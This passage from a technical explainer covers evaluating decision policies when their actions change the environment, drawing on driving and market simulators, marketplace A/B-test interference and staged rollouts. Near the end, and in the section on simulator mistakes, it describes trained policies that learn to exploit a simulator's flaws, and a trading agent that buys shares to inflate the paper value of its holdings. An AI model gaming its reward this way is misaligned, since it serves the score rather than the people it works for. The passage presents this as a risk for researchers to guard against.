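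For a known target policy and known click rates, they prove that the best log shows each item in proportion to the target policy's probability of showing it times the square root of its click rate. Suppose the target policy shows one item 10 percent of the time and another 90 percent, and the first has a click rate of 90 percent and the second 10 percent. The best log shows the first item 25 percent of the time and the second 75 percent. For a policy that always shows the same item, the best log comes from running that policy.

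These designs treat each visit as independent, so they improve the estimate for one more showing of B but don't show whether people tire of it. To learn that, the service would have to randomize runs of showings. If it showed five Bs in a row to a random 1 percent of users and treated everyone else as before, such runs would make up about one sequence in 97 instead of one in 3,125. Likewise, the navigation app could choose at random each morning how many drivers to send to road A. But a log can show the delay from 1,000 cars only if the app sometimes causes that delay.

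### What pessimistic learning protects against

Offline learning compares many policies and picks the one with the highest estimated value, which is often too high by chance. *Pessimistic* methods try to avoid this by subtracting a penalty for weak evidence. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) does this for recommenders that first select a list of candidates and then rank them. Its score is the estimated value minus a constant λ times the average squared weight. The table applies the same idea to items A and B, with λ set to 1 percentage point.

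| Share of showings given to B | Estimated click rate | Average squared weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (logging policy) | 11% | 1 | 10 |
| 60% | 13% | 2 | 11 |
| 100% | 15% | 5 | 10 |

The method chooses the middle policy because it relies less on the rarely shown item. Chapagain proves that, apart from estimation error, the chosen policy's value falls short of the best policy's by at most λ times the best policy's average squared weight, which is 5 points here. The actual shortfall is 2 points if nobody gets tired of B. In simulations and a test based on film ratings from MovieLens, the method chose policies with better support in the log, though not always those with the highest value.

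If people get tired of B, the middle policy will probably do less harm than showing B every time. But this is a side effect of staying close to the logging policy. The penalty measures how well the log covers each separate choice, and Chapagain assumes that interactions are independent. Many pessimistic methods also reduce the penalty as the log grows, because the estimates become more certain. With ten million showings, such a method would choose to show B every time.

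Staying close to the logging policy in each decision may not keep the total effect small. Suppose an app with 10,000 users raises each driver's probability of being sent to road A from 5 to 15 percent. The average squared weight is only 1.2, so a pessimistic method would barely penalize the change. But the app would send 1,000 more cars to road A, adding 20 minutes to every trip there.

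## Can a simulator that reacts to the agent correct for it?

Reweighting can't show how 1,000 extra cars affect road A if the log contains no morning with that many extra cars. A *reactive simulator*, whose other participants respond to what the policy does, can simulate one. But someone has to specify how the road, the drivers or the customers respond, and the log often contains little evidence about that.

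### The same streets with recorded and reactive cars

Driving allows an unusually direct comparison, because researchers can run the same scene with recorded cars and again with reactive ones. A recorded car follows its logged path whatever happens, so if the test car slows down where the original driver kept going, the recorded car behind will hit it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, built a simulator that turns driving logs into three-dimensional scenes, and used it to test four *planners*, programs that choose a car's path from what its sensors detect. In the reactive version, each car keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it. It then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following the car ahead, and later catches up with its recorded schedule. With the settings used here, the gap in meters that a car tries to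 keep is

s* = 2.5 + 1.2v + vΔv/4.9,

where v is its speed in meters per second and Δv is how fast it is closing in. Its acceleration is

2 × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/g)²],

where v₀ is the speed it wants and g the actual gap. Suppose a car is driving at its preferred speed of 10 meters per second, and the test car 15 meters ahead slows to 5. The desired gap is 24.7 meters, so the reactive car brakes at 5.4 meters per second squared. A recorded car would keep going and hit the test car three seconds later.

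The researchers ran 656 episodes with each kind of traffic. They blamed the planner for a collision unless its car was standing still or a faster car hit it from behind. The table shows the number of episodes with each kind of collision.

| Planner | Not at fault, recorded cars | Not at fault, reactive cars | At fault, recorded cars | At fault, reactive cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 50 | 1 | 28 | 32 |
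| UniAD | 52 | 0 | 26 | 29 |
| GaussianFusion | 58 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| VAD | 35 | 0 | 35 | 46 |
| All | 195 | 9 | 113 | 139 |

Reactive traffic removed nearly all the collisions that weren't the planner's fault. With recorded cars, 98 percent of these were rear-end collisions, and only 6 percent followed hard braking by the test car. Most of the time, a recorded car had hit the test car because it wasn't where the original driver had been. Leaving out the agent's influence made the planners look much worse than they were, whereas in trading it usually makes a policy look better.

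According to the paper's abstract, replay also undercounts the collisions that planners cause. All four planners caused more collisions in reactive traffic, but the overall increase was 4 percentage points (95 percent interval −2 to 10), so it could be due to chance. The reactive version also adds cars when fewer than five are moving nearby, which gives the planner more cars to collide with.

The four planners ranked the same with replayed and reactive traffic, although planners next to each other in the ranking were too close to tell apart. Replay would have been nearly as good for choosing a planner, but its estimate of how often the car would crash was about twice as high as the reactive simulator's.

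Neither number is necessarily close to the truth, and Li and colleagues say they haven't tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. The results can depend heavily on the traffic model. When they replaced their traffic with three cars that followed only the IDM formula, about half of the episodes switched between collision and no collision, compared with 5 or 6 percent when they reran the original version. UniAD's driving score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The replacement also left fewer cars on the road, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from how the cars reacted.

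### When a planner's plans determine what it sees next

A driving log doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had moved differently, or what its cameras would have recorded. In an *open-loop* test, the planner receives a recorded situation and produces one plan, which is scored without moving the car. In a *closed-loop* test, the car moves, and the planner plans again using the view from the new position.

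Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied planners that developers had tuned to do well on an open-loop score or something close to it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort. The researchers compared each tuned planner with its untuned version in nearly 290 difficult scenes. In the closed-loop tests, each planner made a new plan every half second for four seconds. The table shows how much tuning changed the average score.

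| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded cars | Closed loop, reactive cars | Closed loop, recorded cars, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.094 | −0.296 | −0.248 | +0.218 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.057 | −0.207 | −0.179 | +0.158 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.050 | −0.380 | −0.358 | +0.136 |
| NoRD | +0.159 | +0.087 | +0.116 | +0.186 |
| TOAD | −0.007 | +0.094 | +0.060 | +0.073 |

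In the first two closed-loop columns, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. Both versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive did much worse there after tuning, even though their open-loop scores had improved. Replacing recorded cars with reactive ones changed these results by less than 0.05, so the other drivers' reactions contributed little to the drop.

Qwen-Drive shows how the tuned planner failed. In about 83 percent of its plans, the car was due to slow down soon. But each new plan set a speed about 2.2 meters per second higher, on average, than the previous plan had set for the same moment, so the car kept speeding up instead. In one scene it went from 4.9 to 17.1 meters per second in four seconds and left the road. An open-loop test can't show this repeated increase because it scores only one plan.

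The last column comes from later runs in which a simulated controller steered the car along the plan, within the limits of a simple model of the car's motion. With the controller, all five tuned planners did better than their untuned versions. In later runs without it, the same three planners again had large losses. Tuning raised the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 without the controller, but lowered it from 66 to 27 with the controller.

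Real cars have controllers, so the losses are probably larger than they would be on a road. They also show that changing one component of the simulator can reverse an improvement. Zhu and colleagues didn't combine the controller with reactive cars in these scenes, but they did on nuPlan, another driving benchmark. There, tuning a planner called Plan-R1 raised its score by 0.034 with recorded cars and 0.067 with reactive ones.

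### Reactions from rules and reactions from data

nuPlan's own reactive cars use the IDM formula, which responds only to whatever is ahead. They stay in the middle of their lanes, and they don't swerve or make room for someone who is turning. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the cars that interact most with the planner's car by a generative model that had learned from recorded traffic. The remaining cars followed their recorded paths. The table shows scores out of 100 on a set of unusually hard scenes.

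| Driver of the test car | Rule-based cars | Learned cars |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 |

PDM-Closed beat PlanTF by 15 points when the other cars were controlled by rules, but lost to it by 6 when they were controlled by learned models. Changing the traffic therefore changed the ranking of the planners, which it didn't do in AETHER. The effect was smaller on randomly chosen scenes, where PDM-Closed scored highest with both kinds of cars.

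PDM-Closed builds its plans with the same car-following formula that drives nuPlan's rule-based cars. Peng and colleagues suggest that rule-based planners benefit from how simply those cars behave. That seems likely, but the new benchmark may be biased toward learned planners. PlanTF and Diffusion-Planner learned from recorded human driving, as did the benchmark's traffic model, so they may do well partly because the simulated cars around them drive similarly.

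The first row is weaker evidence for the learned cars than it looks, because the recorded driver can't react to anything in these tests. Her score depends mainly on whether the other cars do roughly what they did in the recording, and plain replay would reproduce that perfectly without any car reacting to her. A benchmark in which a human driver scores below a simple program is hard to take seriously, so a low score for the recorded driver is a good reason to distrust a traffic model, but a high score is little evidence of how its cars would respond to someone who drives differently.

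Some researchers prefer replay for now. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in a simulator and filled them with recorded traffic from 800 scenes. They left out reactions partly because simulating them for so many road users would be too slow. They also argue that current models can behave erratically at crowded intersections and that nobody has robust criteria for realistic interaction. Their caution is reasonable, but AETHER's results suggest that such a test needs to separate collisions the planner causes from those in which a recorded car drives into it.

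### A large order among recorded and simulated traders

Market simulators can also use either recorded or simulated participants. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) tried both in the same software in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*. They first replayed an hour of recorded orders and inserted a market order twice as large as the best offer or bid. They did this 100 times for purchases and 100 times for sales, starting at different moments, and compared the price with a replay without the extra order.

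The price jumped and then moved back toward its recorded path. It returned completely after sales, but after purchases it moved closer without settling there. The price moves back because the recorded orders keep arriving at their recorded prices and gradually fill the gap.

The researchers then replaced the record with 100 simulated traders. Each had a noisy estimate of what the asset was worth and decided at random whether to buy or sell. The researchers ran every simulation twice, once with the large order and once without it. Both runs used the same random seed, the number that determines all the random draws, so any difference between them must come from the order. This comparison is impossible in a real market because nobody can see what the price would have done without a given order.

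Among simulated traders, the price settled at a new level. Balch and colleagues give several reasons. The agent's order used up offers that later traders would otherwise have accepted, though this effect should fade quickly. The traders who sold to the agent then held fewer shares, which changed how much they would pay for another share. And some traders accept the current best price instead of waiting for the one they want, so a change in the best price changes what they do next.

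The sizes of the two jumps aren't comparable, because the simulated market used larger orders and arbitrary units of time. The researchers also can't say which version is more realistic. They note that most of the literature describes an initial shock followed by a gradual decay, and that some models include a permanent effect.

The difference matters for a policy that splits a large purchase. In the earlier order-book example, buying 1,000 shares cost 2.1 cents a share above the mid-price. Suppose a policy buys 10,000 shares in ten such orders and waits after each one until the replayed price has recovered. Replay charges it 2.1 cents a share every time. If each order really leaves the price one cent higher, the average cost is 6.6 cents a share. A policy trained on replay would learn that waiting removes nearly all of its impact, when in this case it removes less.

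### Jumping to a moment that fits the action

*Consistent Time Travel for Realistic Interactions with Historical Data* (Ragel and Challet, 2024) proposes a way to get reactions without simulated traders. When the agent acts, the program jumps to another moment in the historical data when the market was in a similar state and someone took a similar action. The data from that point on show how real traders behaved after such an action.

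They tested this on *market making*, which means offering to buy and to sell at the same time and earning the difference between the two prices. It works as follows:

1. The agent observes the spread (the gap between the best bid and the best offer), which side of the book has more shares at the best price, and whether it currently owns shares, owes them or has none.
2. It places a buy order and a sell order, each at the best or second-best price, or gets rid of everything it holds.
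3. The program works out which orders the agent would have to add or cancel to do this.
4. If the recorded events that come next don't match, the program searches the same day for moments with the same imbalance and a similar spread, where the same kinds of additions and cancellations follow within 20 events.
5. It picks one of these moments at random and continues from there. If it finds none, it carries on from where it was.

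The researchers used each method to train 48 agents per day on orders for shares in the energy company Total. They tested all the agents both with jumps and with the record in its original sequence. The table shows the average gain per update, in the units of the agents' reward.

| Training | Testing | Same day | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Jumps | 18.6 | 13.2 |
| Sequence | Jumps | 12.5 | 11.7 |
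| Sequence | Sequence | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Jumps | Sequence | 6.2 | 6.1 |

Ignoring the agent's influence made market making look less profitable, although it makes buying a large number of shares look more profitable. Ragel and Challet conclude that ordinary backtests may have led researchers to overestimate how hard it is to train a market maker.

Most of the gap comes from the test rather than from what the agents learned. On other days, with either test method, agents that had trained with that method earned 1.5 more than those that had trained with the other. Changing the test from sequence to jumps raised the gain by 4.1 for agents trained with sequence and by 7.1 for agents trained with jumps. Whether market making is really more profitable therefore depends on whether the test with jumps is right, and there was no live trial to check it.

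The simulator may be too generous to the agent. It jumps to moments when real traders chose to place or cancel certain orders, and they may have had good reasons that don't show up in the spread or the imbalance. The agent would then benefit from their judgment. The model in the two-box problem made a similar mistake when it treated its own blind choice as an informed expert's.

The data also cover only one stock on four days in January 2016. In both kinds of test, the agent's order received a share of each trade in proportion to the order's size, whereas on many exchanges a new order waits behind earlier ones at the same price. The program matches the direction of orders but not their size, so an order for 100,000 shares would bring the same reaction as an order for 100. The method could suit agents that place many small orders, but it can't correct for the impact of a large order.

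### A policy can learn a simulator's mistakes

All of these simulators take their reactions from a log, from someone's assumptions or from both. For AETHER's pedestrian model, for example, Li and colleagues used 1,138 recorded cases to estimate how likely a pedestrian is to step onto the road, based on factors such as how soon the next car would arrive and how long the person had been waiting. This model predicted new cases much better than one that assumed a constant probability. But the recordings rarely showed a car yielding, so the researchers had to set the effect of yielding themselves. When the test car yielded in the simulator, pedestrians crossed earlier in 92 percent of cases, which partly reflects the number the researchers chose.

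Reactions learned from data can also be wrong. Recorded drivers may slow down near a junction because the light ahead is red, and other cars may often merge at the same place. A traffic model trained on these recordings could learn to slow down for any merging car, and its simulated drivers would then yield more readily than real ones.

Such mistakes do more damage in training than in testing, because training pushes the policy toward whatever earns the highest reward. Suppose a car pulls out at 10 meters per second, 4 meters ahead of another that is doing 15. If the second car immediately brakes at 9 meters per second squared, it comes only 1.4 meters closer before the speeds match. A human driver who needs a second to react would close the 4-meter gap and hit the first car before braking. AETHER's cars respond within a quarter of a second, so a policy trained with them could learn to pull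 out into gaps that are too small for human drivers. Li and colleagues have so far used the simulator only for testing, but they plan to train planners in it.

Ragel and Challet warn of the same danger in markets, where an agent might "simply learn to exploit an idiosyncratic weakness of the model" and then do badly in live trading. Zhu and colleagues offer indirect evidence from driving. Tuning improved three planners with a controller and made them worse without one, perhaps because tuning exploited something about the controller, but they note that their results don't prove this.

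A sensible precaution is to test a policy in a different simulator from the one it trained in. If the results differ, as they did for PDM-Closed under nuPlan's two kinds of traffic, at least one simulator must be wrong. Even when the results match, both simulators may have the same error, especially if they were trained on the same logs.

Another approach is to mark where a simulator is likely to fail. AETHER's camera images get worse as the car moves away from its recorded path, so the software labels a step as trusted only if the car is within 2 or 3 meters of that path and within 10 degrees of its direction. About 78 percent of the steps qualified, but 36 percent of the collisions that planners caused happened outside the trusted range. The label covers only the images, though, so a step can be marked as trusted even when a car does something that no recorded driver has had to respond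 to.

### How researchers test for realism

Most tests of realism check whether a simulator's output looks like real data. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) lists many *stylized facts*, patterns that recur across many markets and periods. For example, extreme returns are more common than under a normal distribution, and in most stock markets trading is heaviest just after the opening and just before the close.

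One study compared real US stocks with two simulated markets. One market contained 100 traders who ignored the order book when deciding what to do, and the other mixed 50 of these with traders who followed trends, learned from recent orders or made markets. Both reproduced the extreme returns seen in the real stocks, and the mixed market was generally closer to the real data. But returns in both were too easy to predict from earlier returns, and trading in the mixed market was lightest near the opening and the close, when real trading was heaviest.

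Driving researchers use similar comparisons. In nuPlan-R, Peng and colleagues measured how long cars would take to collide if they kept their current speed and direction. On a scale where zero means a perfect match with recorded traffic, the learned cars scored 0.015 and the rule-based cars 0.062. The rule-based cars also, unrealistically, never left the road, while 4.4 percent of the recorded cars and 4.8 percent of the learned ones did.

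These tests can reject bad simulators, but a recording would pass all of them without reacting to anything. A test for influence has to disturb the simulator and compare its response with the real market's. The list of stylized facts includes market impact, but the published experiments don't test for it. An obvious check would be to see whether an order four times as large moves the simulated price about twice as far, as the square-root law predicts.

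Simulators can still be informative before they pass such a test. Vyetrenko and colleagues mention a study in which researchers at the Nasdaq exchange used simulated traders to examine smaller price steps. In some scenarios, the smaller steps widened the spread between buyers' and sellers' prices, even though they should let the two sides offer closer prices. A replay of old orders could not have revealed this, because the traders who placed them had chosen their prices under the old rules.

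### What simulated users add

Simulated users let researchers run months of recommendations in minutes. Because the researchers also decide what the users like, they can tell a change in clicks from a change in tastes, which they can't do with a log. Chaney and colleagues used such a simulation to show that retraining made people's choices more alike while their tastes stayed the same. The simulation shows that an effect can follow from certain assumptions about users, but real users may not fit those assumptions.

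Two simulated users can both match the log but respond differently to a new policy. In the earlier example of items A and B, the logged policy showed B at random 20 percent of the time, and people clicked on 15 percent of those showings. Suppose one simulated user always clicks on B with a probability of 15 percent. For the other, the probability is 15.25 percent minus one percentage point for each consecutive B shown immediately before, with a minimum of 8 percent. In the log, each showing of B comes after an average of 0.25 consecutive Bs, so the second user also clicks 15 percent of the time. If the new policy always shows B, the first user's click rate stays at 15 percent while the second user's soon falls to 8. A realism test that compared average click rates on the log would accept both users. Distinguishing them would require long runs of B, and the log contains very few.

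A language model can play a user without anyone writing down such a rule, and it can respond to things that no log contains. It may still react unlike real customers. Running a policy that ought to do well, like the oracle in Patel and Chernova's test of household robots, is an easy way to find out how much of a bad result comes from the simulated user.

### Comparisons with live data

Few studies have checked a simulator's reactions against real ones. The driving studies above report no matching road tests, and the market studies include no live trades. OpenAI made one of the few comparisons when it forecast how new models would behave after release, and found that simulating several turns of conversation was no real improvement over replay. Simulating more of the agent's influence doesn't automatically make a simulation more accurate, because the simulated reactions add their own errors.

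Where checks exist, they mostly cover conditions that the old policy produced. Amazon's check of its shipping model, for example, used only shipments from its existing way of placing stock.

Random trades can reveal the average effect of an order on the market, as Capital Fund Management's did. Balch and colleagues argue that real markets don't allow definitive experiments on impact, because we never see how the market would have moved without the order, but this only prevents us from measuring the effect of a single order. The same approach would work for traffic. A test car could slow down slightly at random moments, at a safe distance, while its sensors record how the drivers behind respond. Those measurements would be much better evidence about reactions than ordinary logs, because cars in the logs usually slow down for a reason that the drivers behind can also see and may be reacting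 to.

But safe experiments are small, and people often want a simulator for large changes. If the navigation app measured the delay per car with at most 200 cars, a simulator built on that figure would predict a 40-minute trip with 1,000 cars. If road A jams at 700, the real trip could take much longer.

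## Does a small live trial reveal the effect of full deployment?

A small live trial shows how a new policy performs while nearly everyone else is still under the old one, and the results of full deployment can be very different. A randomized trial involves real users, so it measures the policy's influence on the people who get it. If a new recommender annoys them, they will use the app less than the control group does. But the policy can also affect the control group through something both groups share, such as a stock of goods, a market price or an audience. When the treatment of one unit, such as a user, affects the outcome of another, this is called *interference*.

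### A hundred rooms

Suppose 200 visitors come to a booking site that has 100 rooms. In a trial, half of them see a new policy, under which 70 percent want to book a room, and half see the old one, under which 50 percent do. Together they want 120 rooms. If the site divides the 100 rooms in proportion to demand, visitors under the new policy get about 58 and those under the old policy get about 42, so the measured gain is 40 percent. But either policy would fill all 100 rooms if all 200 visitors saw it, so full deployment would not increase bookings.

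The trial can't distinguish this case from one in which the gain is real.

| Rooms available | Gain in the trial | Gain from full deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 0% |
| 120 | 40% | 20% |
| 140 | 40% | 40% |

A smaller trial doesn't help. If only two of the 200 visitors see the new policy, shortages are negligible and those two book at 69.7 percent on average, compared with 49.8 percent for everyone else. The trial accurately measures what the new policy does for two people, but not what happens when all 200 want more rooms.

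Interference can also make a trial's result too low. If a new feature leads people to post more, their friends in the control group may post more in reply, which narrows the gap between the groups. The result of Amazon's inventory trial could have been too high or too low, because the trial randomized individual products, and shoppers who find one out of stock may buy a similar product from the other group.

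### How large is the error in practice?

An early measurement came from an email campaign at eBay. When someone who received the emails outbids someone who didn't, the treatment group gains a purchase and the control group loses one, so comparing the groups counts the same sale twice. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) reports that the eBay researchers, Blake and Coey, found the usual estimate too high by a factor of about two. Blake and Coey compared auctions in which most bidders were in the same group, which removes interference within an auction but not between auctions.

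The best direct evidence comes from an Airbnb experiment that compared two ways of running the same trial. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers varied the fees that guests paid on 2.6 million listings from March 16 to 21, 2019. They first grouped the listings into clusters that the same travelers tended to view. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned higher or lower fees to each listing separately, and in the rest they gave every listing in a cluster the same fees.

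When listings were assigned individually, the higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. When whole clusters were assigned together, the estimated reduction was 0.277. So about 20 percent of the first estimate was due to interference, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Travelers who saw both kinds of listing probably chose the cheaper ones, so the control group gained bookings that the treatment group lost. Hosts probably weren't reacting to each other, since only 21 percent had looked at another listing in their area during the previous month.

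The true error is probably larger, because travelers also compare listings in different clusters. Holtz and colleagues use a simple model in which a listing's bookings change by β if its own fee rises, and by γ times the share of its competitors whose fees rise. Full deployment changes bookings by β + γ. Assigning listings separately measures only β, because both groups face the same mix of competitors. If a share s of a listing's competitors are in its own cluster, assigning whole clusters measures β + γs. The Airbnb results imply that γs is 0.068. If the clusters contained half of each listing's competitors (an illustrative figure), γ would be 0.136 and the true loss only 0.209 bookings per listing. The trial also lasted six days, so it couldn't show whether hosts would eventually lower their prices or leave.

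### Choosing what to randomize

The simplest remedy is to randomize whichever side of the market is in short supply. If the booking site had applied the new policy to half the rooms instead of half the visitors, both kinds of room would have filled up and the trial would have correctly shown no gain. Johari, Li and colleagues (2020) prove in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* that randomizing listings gives the right answer when customers greatly outnumber the available listings, and that randomizing customers gives the right answer when listings are plentiful. The Airbnb experiment randomized listings, and consistent with this result, its estimated error was larger where demand was low (29 percent, compared with 12 percent elsewhere), though the difference could be due to chance.

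For markets in between, Johari and colleagues propose randomizing both sides and applying the new policy only when a treated customer looks at a treated listing. Comparing the four combinations helps estimate how much customers compete with each other and how much listings do. In simulations, this reduced the error but made the results somewhat noisier. But a company can't always apply a policy to individual pairs. For instance, a new search algorithm ranks all the listings a customer sees.

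Assigning whole clusters works for more kinds of policy, but it reduces precision because a cluster counts as roughly one observation, however many listings it contains. In Holtz and Aral's simulation with 8,855 Airbnb listings around Miami, clustering removed up to 62 percent of the bias but raised the typical total error by up to 75 percent. In the real Airbnb experiment, the clustered part needed three times as many listings as the unclustered part to reach about the same precision. Holtz and colleagues prove that clustering never increases the bias if the treatment pushes demand for all treated listings in the same direction. The proof doesn't cover a pricing algorithm that makes some listings more attractive and others less so.

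LinkedIn has a related problem when it measures how a new feed affects the people who write posts. It changes the feed for only some readers, and most writers have readers with the new feed and readers with the old one. In *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, Su and Yan (2026) describe how LinkedIn assigns each writer to a group and then tries to put that writer's readers in the same group. With an earlier version of this method, about 30 percent of writers' connections, weighted by past interactions, were with readers in the wrong group. Discarding the writers with the most misplaced readers removed 85 percent of writers but lowered that share by only 1.3 points, because readers still followed writers in both groups. The new method discards a few writers at a time and reassigns their readers to the writers who remain. This cut misplaced connections to below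 10 percent and doubled the statistical power.

If writers respond in proportion to the share of their readers who have the new feed, a trial with 30 percent of connections misplaced compares writers at 70 percent exposure with writers at 30 percent, so it measures only 40 percent of the full effect. With 10 percent misplaced, it measures 80 percent. Su and Yan offer one correction for the missing part of the effect and another because the writers left in the trial aren't typical. But the method typically starts by dropping the 0.1 percent of writers with the largest networks, and reweighting the others may not reveal how the dropped writers would respond.

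### Switching a whole market on and off

A *switchback* trial gives everyone in a market the same policy and switches between the old and new policies at random times. The booking site would fill 100 rooms a day under either policy, so it would see that the new policy had gained nothing.

The main difficulty is that effects carry over from one period to the next. If a ride-hailing policy leaves all the drivers on one side of the city at noon, whichever policy runs at 12:05 will start with them there. Analysts can ignore the data from just after each switch. If the leftover effect shrinks by 63 percent every hour, about 5 percent of it remains after three hours. But this doesn't work when effects last longer than the periods between switches. Airbnb guests often visit the site over days or weeks before booking, so a guest may see both policies before making a decision. Frequent changes to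 prices or features also annoy people.

Switching policies daily in a single market for four weeks gives only 28 observations. *Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference* (Jia, Kallus and Yu, 2023) studies a design that the delivery company DoorDash uses, in which each region gets its own random sequence of policies. Twenty regions over four weeks would give 560 observations and, if the regions didn't affect each other, a standard error about 4.5 times smaller.

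Drivers move between regions, though, so the set of people who affect each other keeps changing. Jia, Frazier and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference*, allow for this by regrouping people at the start of each period, for example by location. Each driver then keeps the assigned policy until the period ends, even after leaving the region. The paper's error bounds assume that people's movements don't depend on which policy they get. This is another no-influence assumption, and it would be false for a policy that decides where to send drivers.

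### Counting what each action costs later

Another approach keeps the ordinary randomized trial but changes the calculation. Suppose a site rents out one cottage. Each day the cottage is free, there is a 50 percent chance that someone looks at it. That person has a 50 percent chance of booking under the old policy and a 60 percent chance under the new one. Once booked, the cottage has a 50 percent chance of becoming free each day. Over 1,000 days, the old policy would bring about 167 bookings and the new one 188, a gain of 21. A trial that chose between the policies at random each day would suggest a gain of 32, because its estimate doesn't account for each booking making the cottage unavailable to later visitors.

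*Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the *Differences-in-Q's* estimator, which corrects for this by crediting each action with the total future reward that follows it, usually written Q in reinforcement learning. During the trial, each booking prevents an average of 0.35 later bookings, so it adds only 0.65 bookings overall. Multiplying 32 by 0.65 gives 21, which is almost exactly right.

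The estimate still has a small bias, because it measures the loss from blocking the cottage under the trial's mixture of policies instead of under the new policy alone. If the new policy changes the chances of what happens next by at most δ, this bias is proportional to δ², which is tiny when the change is small. The bias of an ordinary comparison is proportional to δ, as is the effect itself. Importance weighting could remove the bias, but Farias and colleagues prove that in a rental market like this one, the variance of any unbiased method grows exponentially with the number of homes. The variance of their own estimator grows only in proportion to that number.

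They also tested Differences-in-Q's in a simulation of ride-hailing in Manhattan, with three changes to how the service assigns drivers. The true effects were 0.5, −0.9 and −4.6 percent. It was the only method that got the direction right in all three cases, so a company that relied on the others could have rejected an improvement or launched a harmful change.

Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, has since implemented Differences-in-Q's, as Farias, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Correcting for Interference in Experiments*. In their example, a viewer has 30 minutes to spend and, if time allows, watches an ordinary video for 15 minutes and a high-definition one for 20. If each video is equally likely to be either kind, high-definition videos get an average of 16.25 minutes and ordinary ones 13.75. The trial therefore shows a gain of 2.5 minutes per video, although every session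 lasts exactly 30 minutes. Differences-in-Q's adds up all the viewing from each video onward and estimates no gain.

In a simulator of Douyin's system, the method reduced mean squared error by 99 percent compared with the best alternative. But it counts only what happens within a session, so it would miss viewers who gradually lose interest in the app. The Douyin version also requires that the treatment not change how likely the app is to show each video, which is reasonable for a test of picture quality but not for a test of a new recommender.

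### Rolling out in stages

Many companies release a new policy to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, and so on. They can use these stages to measure the policy's influence if they compare results across stages, not just between groups within each stage. The table shows what the booking site with 100 rooms would see.

| Visitors with the new policy | Booking rate, new policy | Booking rate, old policy | Rooms filled |
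|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7% | 49.8% | 100 |
| 10% | 67.3% | 48.1% | 100 |
| 50% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 100 |
| 90% | 51.5% | 36.8% | 100 |
| 100% | 50.0% | – | 100 |

At every stage, visitors with the new policy book 40 percent more often than the others. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2021) find in *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* that treating a very large or very small share of users can reduce bias but makes the results noisier. Here, treating 90 percent shrinks the gap only from 20 percentage points to 15.

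The trend across rollout sizes is much more informative. Both booking rates fall as the rollout grows, and the total never rises. Extending a straight line through each group's results at 10 and 50 percent rollout would give a predicted booking rate of 47 percent with the new policy everywhere and 50 percent with the old one everywhere. This prediction is slightly too pessimistic, but much closer to the truth than a 40 percent gain.

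Demand may also change between stages for other reasons, such as the start of the holiday season. Randomly assigning different shares to different cities at the same time is therefore better than comparing one city's results in May with its results in July.

A threshold may not show up in the early stages of a rollout. If the booking site has 120 rooms, it has enough for everyone until half the visitors have the new policy. Up to that point, total bookings rise from 100 to 120, as predicted from the trial, and extending that line gives 140 at full deployment. But bookings stop at 120 because the rooms run out. The site could have foreseen this by counting its empty rooms, so it helps to track how close a shared resource is to its limit as well as how users respond.

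Slow effects are harder to detect. If each stage lasts two weeks, the rollout may be complete before people change their habits or suppliers change their prices. Keeping a small group on the old policy for a year would show slow changes in users, but like the experiments on social media feeds, it would miss changes that reach both groups, such as creators making different videos.

A company should decide in advance which results will make it stop the rollout. A worsening control group is one of the clearest signs, since nobody has changed anything for those users directly. The booking site's control group falls from 50 to 42 percent by the halfway stage, when the comparison between groups still looks excellent. Other good reasons to stop are a total that no longer grows with the rollout, prices or waiting times outside the range seen at earlier stages, and effects that persist after the company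 switches the policy off in one city. If switching it off doesn't restore the old conditions, the company may not be able to undo the next stage either.

### When a trial is too risky

A staged rollout is safe only if the company can detect harm and stop it before it spreads. The flash crash of 2010 unfolded within minutes, so a daily review of a trading program's results would have come too late. Because of interference, a trial limited to a few users can still harm other people. For example, a navigation app that jams a road delays every driver on it, including those who don't use the app.

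A trial large enough to detect a rare harm may cause many instances of it. Suppose a serious accident happens on one in 10,000 trips, and a new driving policy would double that rate. A trial would need about 235,000 trips in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, and by then the new policy would have caused about 24 extra accidents. Stopping early would prevent some of these, but a trial of 1,000 trips would most likely have no accidents, so the company would learn almost nothing about whether the policy was safe.

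## What does an agent do once training shows it its own influence?

Reactive simulators and live trials expose an agent to its own influence during training. This makes its estimates more accurate, but the agent may also learn to raise its score by changing the market or the people it is supposed to serve.

Suppose a trading policy owns a million shares of a stock, and its score is the market value of everything it holds. If buying 10,000 more shares raises the price by one cent, the purchase costs at most $100 extra, while the existing shares gain $10,000 on paper. A policy trained on recorded prices can't learn to exploit this, and it underestimates the cost of large orders, because its orders don't move those prices. A policy trained in a simulator with lasting market impact estimates those costs correctly, but it may learn to keep buying just to raise the value of what it owns. Much of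 that gain would disappear when it sold.

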